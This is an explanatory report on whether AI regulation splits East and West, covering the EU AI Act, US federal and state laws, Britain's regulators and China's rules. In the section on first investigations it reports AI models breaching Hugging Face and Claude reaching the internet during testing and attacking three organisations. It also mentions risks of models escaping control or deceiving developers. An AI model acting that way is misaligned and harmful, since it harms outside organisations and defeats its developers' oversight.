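# Is There an East-West Divide in AI Regulation, and What Does It Mean for International Coordination?

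## What is meant by an East-West divide in AI regulation?

The East-West divide in AI regulation is a supposed split between Western governments, which control artificial intelligence through strict and binding law, and Asian governments, which prefer light and voluntary guidance. The idea goes back to a Reuters story of 11 October 2023, *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*. It described a confidential draft of a guide to AI ethics and governance that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had sent to technology companies for comment. The draft suggested that Southeast Asia would not follow the European Union's planned AI law, the AI Act, even though EU officials had toured Asia earlier that year to persuade governments to do so.

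ASEAN's draft was voluntary, like all its policies, and was meant to guide the rules that each member might write at home. It had no category of unacceptable risk, whereas the EU was preparing to ban some uses of AI. ASEAN also wanted companies to consider cultural differences between countries, a sensitive matter in a region where Thailand, for example, outlaws criticism of its monarchy. Under the draft, companies would assess the risks of their systems and train people in AI governance, but they and local regulators would decide the details. Senior officials in three ASEAN member states told Reuters that the EU had rushed to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits.

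The phrase itself appeared the same day, when the website DailyAI, in *ASEAN takes a business-friendly approach to AI regulation* (2023), judged worldwide adoption of the AI Act increasingly unlikely and an "East-West split in AI regulation" more probable. Its evidence was the ASEAN draft and a remark by Yutaka Matsuo, chair of Japan's AI strategy council, that the EU rules were a "little too strict". When ASEAN published the final guide in February 2024, the German broadcaster DW, in *AI regulations* (2024), asked in its headline what the EU could learn from "Asia", though the article was almost entirely about Southeast Asia. An academic paper, *Comparative Analysis of ASEAN AI Guide and EU AI Act*, presented the two texts as "contrasting regulatory philosophies".

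This was weak support for a claim about half the world, and some of the early coverage already included evidence against it. DailyAI mentioned in passing that China restricts what AI systems may produce about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, which is not light-touch regulation. An IBM executive told Reuters that the ASEAN draft closely matched a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Grace Yuehan Wang made the same comparison in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance* in February 2024 and concluded that ASEAN was not taking sides among the great powers. Eight months before the Reuters story, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, had treated the EU and China as the two governments to study. These pioneers of AI regulation were a Western power and an Eastern one.

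To check whether there is an East-West divide, we have to define which countries belong to each side. Here, the West means the EU, the United States, Britain and their close partners outside Asia, and the East means China, Southeast Asia, Japan, South Korea and India. These groupings are a convention, and writers draw them differently. For example, an Asia Times commentary on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 counted Australia among the Asian countries.

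### Law, guidelines and risk

Binding law is law that a state can enforce with penalties. Cumulative fines under the EU's 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had reached €6 billion by 2026, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam*. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that a company can ignore without breaking the law.

In both the West and the East, rules for the newest kind of AI, general-purpose models, are usually soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. These are large models that can be used for many tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched for provisions bearing on these models in the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, Japan, India and Brazil.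 Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law.

The two kinds of law are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A bank that disregards guidance from the supervisor that licenses it can expect to be questioned at its next inspection. For this reason, Schwab and colleagues classed fifteen of the 21 provisions they found in financial services as enforceable soft law, although none of them came from a statute.

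The AI Act is binding law that its makers call risk-based. When the EU's Council of member governments adopted it in 2024, it described the approach as "the higher the risk to cause harm to society, the stricter the rules", as quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. The Act forbids the riskiest practices. Makers of high-risk systems, for example in hiring, lending or health care, have to meet requirements on data quality, risk assessment and transparency. These requirements carry most of the law's force, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. ASEAN's draft was also about risk, but it largely left companies to sort uses of AI into grades of risk, which the legislature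 does in the EU.

ASEAN had little choice but to make its AI guide voluntary. It has no power to make laws, and its members, which range from liberal democracies to one-party communist states, decide by consensus. A Southeast Asian AI Act would have required a treaty that every member accepted. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* explains that the guide has no enforcement mechanism and does not override national legislation, in keeping with ASEAN's policy of non-interference. Members were still free to pass their own laws. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told DW in 2024 that ASEAN governments had not ruled out comprehensive laws like the EU's, and Indonesia had already announced plans for one. The initial contrast between the EU's AI Act and ASEAN's guide was therefore lopsided, because ASEAN, unlike the EU, cannot legislate.

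### The Brussels effect

The ASEAN draft made news because the EU had grown used to being imitated. *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 law article by Anu Bradford, named the EU's ability to regulate world markets on its own, without treaties or pressure. Her later essay, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, explains that large companies must obey European rules to gain access to the European market. Because making a separate, laxer version of a product for everybody else costs money, they often apply the strictest standard, usually the European one, everywhere. Scholars call this the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when foreign governments write European rules into their own statutes.

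Data protection is the model case for both. Meta chose to extend GDPR protections to all of its 2.2 billion users at the time, Google changed its privacy policy worldwide, and Microsoft built the EU's standards into its products. By 2023, Bradford writes, nearly 150 countries had privacy laws, most of them similar to the EU's. Southeast Asia was part of this trend. The Diplomat's *Will Asia Follow the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (June 2023) credited the GDPR with inspiring most of Asia's new privacy laws, in whole or in part, and asked whether AI regulation would follow the same pattern.

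Bradford thought the AI Act might influence AI systems outside Europe. She argued that developers who trained a system on European data would come under the Act, and would have to retrain the system without that data to escape it elsewhere. One reason to doubt this, which Schwab and colleagues take from a 2026 paper, is that companies can limit AI compliance to one market more easily than they could with privacy compliance. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, so they then had nothing to gain from keeping a weaker version for other markets. An AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe. The argument is weaker for the most advanced models, because some European safety measures may require changes to the model itself, and a second version would be expensive.

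Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds a political reason why countries may not copy the EU's AI Act. Many governments now want their own language models, national AI companies and control over data. Critics in France and Germany also say that the Act burdens start-ups. If Mok is right, a country may decline to copy the Act for industrial reasons that have little to do with being Asian.

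### Bradford's three models

Bradford also offers a three-way alternative to the East-West divide. In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, which the essay condenses, the United States, China and the European Union compete to shape the digital economy, each with its own model. The market-driven American model protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and reflects distrust of government intervention. The state-driven Chinese model uses technology to serve economic growth and the Communist Party's political control. In the rights-driven European model, regulators step in to protect fundamental rights, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains. The American model spreads abroad through American technology companies, the Chinese through the networks and data centres that Chinese firms build, and the European through regulation.

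This does not divide countries into East and West. The United States and the EU start from opposite views of what government is for. Bradford expected the American model to lose ground, leaving other countries to choose between the European and Chinese models, with democracies leaning towards the European one and authoritarian governments towards the Chinese one. She included Japan and South Korea among the countries increasingly emulating European digital rules. A few weeks later, Reuters named the same two countries as examples of a relaxed approach to AI. Both descriptions could be true, since Bradford was writing about digital regulation in general, but they show how much a country's classification depends on which rules one looks at.

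Bradford's three-power scheme is also dated. Replying to reviewers of *Digital Empires* in 2025, she conceded that the coalition she had hoped for between the United States and Europe no longer seemed within reach, and warned that the EU was losing confidence in its own model. She also accepted that three powers were too few and that Brazil and India deserved more attention. Her scheme remains useful as a competing hypothesis. If it is right, the widest gaps are between the United States, the EU and China, so one of them lies within the West.

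### Four meanings of "divide"

People who speak of a divide may have any of four things in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An East-West divide may mean a difference in values. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch minister for digitalisation, was talking about values when she told Reuters that countries needed to "come together on the basic principles of human rights". She thought Europe and Southeast Asia were close enough to do so. Values are hard to infer from official texts. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, examined 327 documents on AI from ASEAN, the African Union, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20 group of large economies, and found the same ten priorities in all four bodies, including gender equality and climate policy. This is agreement about topics, and governments that all put "AI and work" on the agenda can still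 want opposite things from it.

People may also mean a difference in legal instruments, where one government passes a statute and another publishes a guide. Reuters reported this difference in 2023, and it is the easiest to observe. Turobov and colleagues think it matters less than it seems because different instruments can serve the same purpose, which they call functional equivalence. For example, the EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in AI systems, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. However, they studied policy documents, so they can establish only that governments share an aim. To find out whether a notice to users reduces bias as much as a legal duty does, one would have to measure bias in the systems themselves.

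The strictness of AI rules, meaning how much they demand and of whom, is separate from their legal form. Japan has had an AI statute since May 2025, but *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) points out that it sets national objectives and imposes no obligations on developers. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, is binding and reaches foreign companies. Counting statutes would therefore group the two countries together, even though their laws differ greatly in the duties they impose. Haggard and McKinney, both with the AI Diplomatic Engagement Network, warn against speaking of a single "Asian model."

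The last meaning concerns alliances, or which governments work together and in which organisations. In this sense the old West still exists to some extent. The United States and the EU often line up in the G7 and the OECD, two clubs of advanced economies, while China prefers to work through the United Nations, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. But at the 2025 Paris summit, American representatives challenged the EU's preferred approach, which centred on human rights, and GIGA's *From Global Governance to Nationalism* describes the result as a "stark divide" between them. ASEAN takes up American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time. A country's alliances need not match its regulation, since allies can regulate AI in opposite ways and countries with nearly identical laws can refuse to sit in the same organisation.

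### A test for the claim

An East-West divide exists, in any of these senses, if three conditions hold. Governments on each side must resemble one another more than they resemble governments on the other side, the pattern must last, and region must explain it better than income, legal tradition or alliances do.

The claim about resemblance would fail if countries differed as much within each group as between the groups. A single exception would not refute it, since groups can have outliers. The short profiles in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) give a first idea of the differences within each group. Japan and Singapore make extensive use of coordination and guidance for industry, while South Korea has a comprehensive statute. On the Western side, the EU has a law built around risk classes, while Britain relies on its existing sector regulators. In this respect,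 Singapore looks closer to Britain than to South Korea.

How long a divide lasts matters because AI policy changes quickly. In October 2023, the month of the Reuters story, President Biden signed an executive order with reporting requirements for safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. A comparison made in 2026 would therefore describe Western policy differently from one made in 2023, even leaving aside the EU's postponement.

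The condition on causes is the hardest to satisfy, because region correlates with many other factors. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told DW that smaller and developing countries avoid heavy regulation for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. That would explain much of Southeast Asia's caution about regulating, but it would apply equally in Africa or Latin America. It is also an incomplete explanation, since Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. Legal tradition could explain other similarities, such as those between Singapore and Britain, which share the common law. Alliances could explain what Japan and South Korea do, since both depend on the United States for their defence.

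Studies that group countries by their national AI strategies, without deciding on the groups beforehand, have found little evidence that countries divide by region. *How countries write their AI futures*, published in 2026, found clusters that matched neither geography nor the American, European and Chinese models. One cluster contained Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates. But a strategy mostly states what a government hopes to get from AI, and countries with similar hopes may still pass very different laws.

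## How do the European Union, the United States and Britain regulate AI?

The European Union regulates AI through one statute, the United States through executive orders and state laws, and Britain mainly through existing regulators. Their approaches are most alike for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and differ most for everyday uses such as hiring and lending.

### The EU's AI Act

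The AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Article 2 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts military systems and most research.

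A company's duties depend mainly on the purpose for which it offers its system. Makers of spam filters and AI-enabled video games have no new duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the same category.

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Some bans have wide exceptions. Police may not scan faces in public places in real time, but a member state can allow it when they are looking for a missing person, investigating any of 16 kinds of serious crime or trying to prevent a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, according to the European Commission's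 *Scope and objectives*.

The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI, such as "nudification" apps, that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, forbids companies to sell systems intended for this purpose, as well as ordinary image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The same regulation loosened the Act elsewhere by postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

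A system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a product that already needs outside testing under EU law, as some medical software does, or a safety component of such a product. The second is when its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services such as credit.

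Software that sorts job applications falls under Annex III. Its maker will have to assess and reduce the risks, use training data good enough to limit discrimination, keep logs, write technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee the system. Before selling the software, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the software meets these requirements. In most Annex III areas the maker does this check itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. The maker then registers the software in a public EU database. An employer who buys it also has duties, such as assigning someone to supervise it and telling applicants that it is used to help judge them.

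### The postponement

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet because they were postponed. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the proposal, the requirements would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready, with the current dates serving only as final deadlines. The adopted text keeps those dates but drops the link to standards, so the requirements will apply then whether or not the standards are ready. It entered into force six days before the requirements were originally due to apply, on 2 August 2026.

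Lawmakers' official reasons for the delay, given in the preamble, were that the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were behind schedule, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, had missed their deadline of August 2025. Standards are voluntary, but if a company follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without them, the company has to guess what an inspector will accept. Technology companies had also lobbied for more time.

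Lawmakers maintained that the amendments would not reduce protection, but this is hard to reconcile with the exemption for products already on sale. A high-risk system launched before the deadline has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2030 that has never gone through a conformity assessment, provided that the maker launched it before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. A longer delay exempts more products. The exemption may matter less for software that developers redesign often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

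The regulation also narrowed the rules for AI in products. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not have a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Machinery moved to a separate law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

These are the current dates and the maximum fines for companies. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small firms.

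| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
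| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

### Transparency and general-purpose models

The transparency duties came into force on schedule. Companies that offer chatbots must tell users they are dealing with a machine, and companies that offer generative AI must put machine-readable marks in the text, sound, images and video it produces. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must label it. Anthropic plans to mark text in a way readers cannot notice and to offer a tool that detects the marks, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

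The exceptions depend heavily on context. A chatbot needs no notice if it is obvious that users are talking to AI, and there are exceptions for deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic works. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, objected that satire may no longer be obvious once someone reposts it elsewhere (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

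General-purpose models need separate rules because they have no single intended purpose. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A provider can contest this by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

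Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way.

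In the first year, the Commission could discuss these duties with companies but could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It still regards technical discussions as "a first tool of choice", according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use the new powers when those discussions are not enough.

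A shortage of staff is another reason for restraint. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

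### The first investigations

The first formal investigations may concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

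The Commission faces a difficulty because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers risk assessment at that stage.

Some arguments support the Commission's position. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the Act's rules on such testing concern planned trials with a written protocol, and nobody planned these attacks. Some duties also begin before release, since a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. If either company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, the exemption might not cover the test. If the exemption does apply, the EU's rules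 have a gap, because a model can harm outsiders during testing.

### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. Older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and medical devices apply to AI, but most federal policy on frontier models comes from the president. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot create general duties for private companies unless legislation authorizes them, and the next president can revoke it.

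President Trump's AI policy changed several times in 2026. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). On 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more government oversight, Trump rejected new limits and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Two weeks later, he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

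In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means checks that companies accept voluntarily or the White House arranges with them, and "robust regulation" means legal duties enforced by a regulator. The June order and the September accord fit this reading, though Trump has not defined either term.

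The federal government intervenes in the AI industry even without a statute. Boak (2026) reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that one of the company's more advanced models was temporarily banned. Under the AI Act, the Commission must follow a set procedure before restricting a model. American companies face fewer written rules but have a harder time predicting what the government will do.

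### State laws on frontier models

States have partly filled the gap left by Congress, and Republicans in Washington have tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order did not overturn any state law, which only Congress, the courts or the states themselves can do.

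California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

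When these companies release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not give the state power to approve models before release or withdraw them afterwards.

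New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and it now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. New York sets a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, giving developers 72 hours. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

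California's law goes further than the EU's in one respect, because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. It has no general exemption for work before release. Yet it might not have required a report on incidents like those of summer 2026. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

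### Britain's existing regulators

Britain has no general AI statute. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, for instance, the Financial Conduct Authority with financial firms, and the medicines regulator with medical devices. The principles are not binding, but these regulators can enforce the laws they already administer.

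This approach works best when an AI product falls clearly within one regulator's field. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could act because the Online Safety Act covers social networks. It said it could not investigate images made on the separate Grok service, because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. In February the government promised to close this gap. The EU dealt with the same kind of harm by adding the ninth ban to the AI Act.

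Britain's Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models through legislation, but it had published no bill by the start of 2026. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would create a central AI authority. Such bills seldom become law without government support. For frontier models, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute has considerable technical expertise but no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

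### Is there one Western approach?

The EU, the United States and Britain share much of their vocabulary on AI. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. California uses almost the same words, and both definitions resemble one from the OECD, to which the United States and Britain belong. The EU, California and New York all use computing power to identify models that need special attention, and all require large developers to assess severe risks and report certain incidents. A developer can therefore reuse much of its safety documentation across these jurisdictions. Britain and the US federal government also test models, but with the companies' consent.

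The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the largest EU fine under the rules for general-purpose models would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also remove a model from the EU market. Britain has no law requiring developers to let the AI Security Institute test their models.

The EU and the United States conflict most sharply over discrimination. The EU will require makers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump treated some laws of this type as a threat to accuracy and instructed officials to identify state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". A company that adjusts a hiring system to satisfy the EU could therefore be making a change that the White House objects to when an American state requires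 it. The administration has attacked the EU's digital rules more generally.

AI regulation varies across the West and within the United States. On frontier models, California and New York are closer to the EU than to the Trump administration, because they impose legal duties and it prefers voluntary commitments. The federal government and Britain both rely on voluntary testing, but British ministers have promised a law while Trump opposes robust regulation. Of the three, only the EU has a general set of AI rules for uses such as hiring and credit, and companies do not have to follow them until December 2027. These governments all expect frontier developers to test their models for severe risks and share some of the results, but they agree on much less than descriptions of a strict, law-based West suggest.

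## How does China regulate AI?

China regulates AI through binding rules that each cover one technology or use, and it has no general AI law. The rules strictly limit what AI services may show the Chinese public. For severe risks, such as a model escaping human control, China relies mostly on voluntary guidance, as Britain and the US federal government do.

### One technology at a time

When a new technology worries officials, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, writes a rule for it, often together with other ministries. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. The rules are administrative measures, so they do not need the legislature's approval, and they are based on older statutes about cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Standards bodies then work out the technical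 details. Companies must follow mandatory national standards. Recommended standards are not binding, but regulators often refer to them when judging whether a company has complied with the law.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* gives the dates of the main rules:

| Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force since 1 March 2022 | Binding |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) | In force since 10 January 2023 | Binding |
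| Generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 | Binding |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory standard |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Statute, but no new duties for developers |
| Ethics review | Issued in early April 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis |
| AI agents | Issued on 8 May 2026 | Guidelines |
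| AI companions | In force since 15 July 2026 | Binding |

The first rule covers the algorithms that choose what people see in a news feed or an online shop. Officials feared that platforms could use these algorithms to manipulate public opinion. Companies must explain how their algorithms work and let users switch off personalisation, and they may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also register the algorithm and carry out a security assessment. The later rules on synthetic media and chatbots repeat this requirement.

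The deep synthesis rule followed the spread of deepfakes and cloned voices. Providers must verify their users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, and label output that could mislead the public. The rule's definition of deep synthesis was broad enough to include software that writes text, so China had a binding rule that covered chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The CAC and six other bodies still wrote a separate rule for generative AI, because the older rules did not cover questions about the training data and reliability of large language models.

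In September 2025, China began requiring AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a label hidden in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell users when content is AI-generated. The EU's comparable requirement to add machine-readable marks took effect eleven months later.

The amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk monitoring and oversight. The amendment brought AI governance into a national statute, but the research group Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, regards the clause mainly as a policy signal.

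### The rules of 2026

Three sets of rules from 2026 cover matters that the generative AI rule barely addressed. Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier measures focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics, autonomous agents or emotional chatbots.

The rule on AI companions applies to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers must warn users against excessive use and step in when someone shows signs of addiction or extreme emotion. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service.

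Some requirements became lighter between the December 2025 draft and the final text. The draft's definition could have covered almost any chatbot, whereas the final rule exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user brought up self-harm. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Protections for children became stricter over the same period.

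Like the Chinese draft, the law on AI companions that California passed in October 2025 requires chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, remind them to take breaks and refer people at risk of self-harm to professional help. Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). Enforcement differs much more. Californians can sue a company for damages, while in China the CAC supervises companies directly and tells them in more detail what to build.

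The ethics rule requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin. A draft asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops this condition. Outside experts must also review some projects, including models with a large influence on public opinion and highly autonomous systems used where a failure could endanger people.

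China has so far issued only guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines of May 2026 promote the use of agents in 19 areas and call for safety. In July a standards committee advised organisations to give agents as little access as possible, log what they do and decide in advance which operations a person must confirm. Several government agencies had already issued warnings after the agent OpenClaw became popular early in the year.

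### How a chatbot reaches the public

If a company in Hangzhou builds a chatbot that only its own staff use, the generative AI rule does not apply, because the rule excludes research and development that the public cannot access. The company must complete a filing with the CAC before offering the chatbot to people in China, whether through an app or a programming interface for other developers.

The company starts with its training data, which has to come from lawful sources. It also has to protect personal information and take steps against discrimination. Recommended national standards describe how to check the sources, filter out unlawful material and manage the people who label the data.

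It then tests what the chatbot produces. The generative AI rule requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" but gives no method for measuring whether a model does so. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity standards body that works under the CAC's guidance, issued one several months later. Its standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and every kind of output that the service offers. The company must update the bank at least once a month and build safeguards against 31 main risks, as described in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

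The results go into a security self-assessment, which runs to more than 100 pages and also covers where the training data came from. A company cannot enter the market without completing the registration procedure, although the procedure's Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record and suggests mere notification. According to Lawfare, 748 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2025, and another 435 applications that rely on registered models had gone through a separate filing. The EU's AI Act does not require an ordinary chatbot to register before entering the market.

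After the launch, the company has to label the chatbot's output, handle complaints and protect minors. If the chatbot offers emotional companionship, the 2026 rule also applies. If the company breaks the rules, authorities can fine it under China's wider data and cybersecurity laws. They can also issue a warning, suspend the service or the company's business licence, or block the service, which may be worse for a chatbot company than a fine.

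### Political control, user protection and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials use it for at least three aims: keeping forbidden political content from the public, protecting users from harm, and making sure AI systems work as intended and stay under human control. A chatbot that does well on one of these aims can still do badly on another.

China's most detailed AI tests concern political control. The generative AI rule bans content that endangers national security or the socialist system, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Some of the 31 risks in the standard match international practice, but China Media Project found that the procedure prioritizes the regime's political security. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests may therefore do well in a Chinese safety test even if it would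 help a hacker.

In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that this control extends beyond China. The Communist Party's limits on information become part of the models, so companies and governments abroad that adopt them may spread the Party's preferred accounts of events. How far these limits persist depends on how developers access a model, because they can retrain one they have downloaded but not one they use through a Chinese website.

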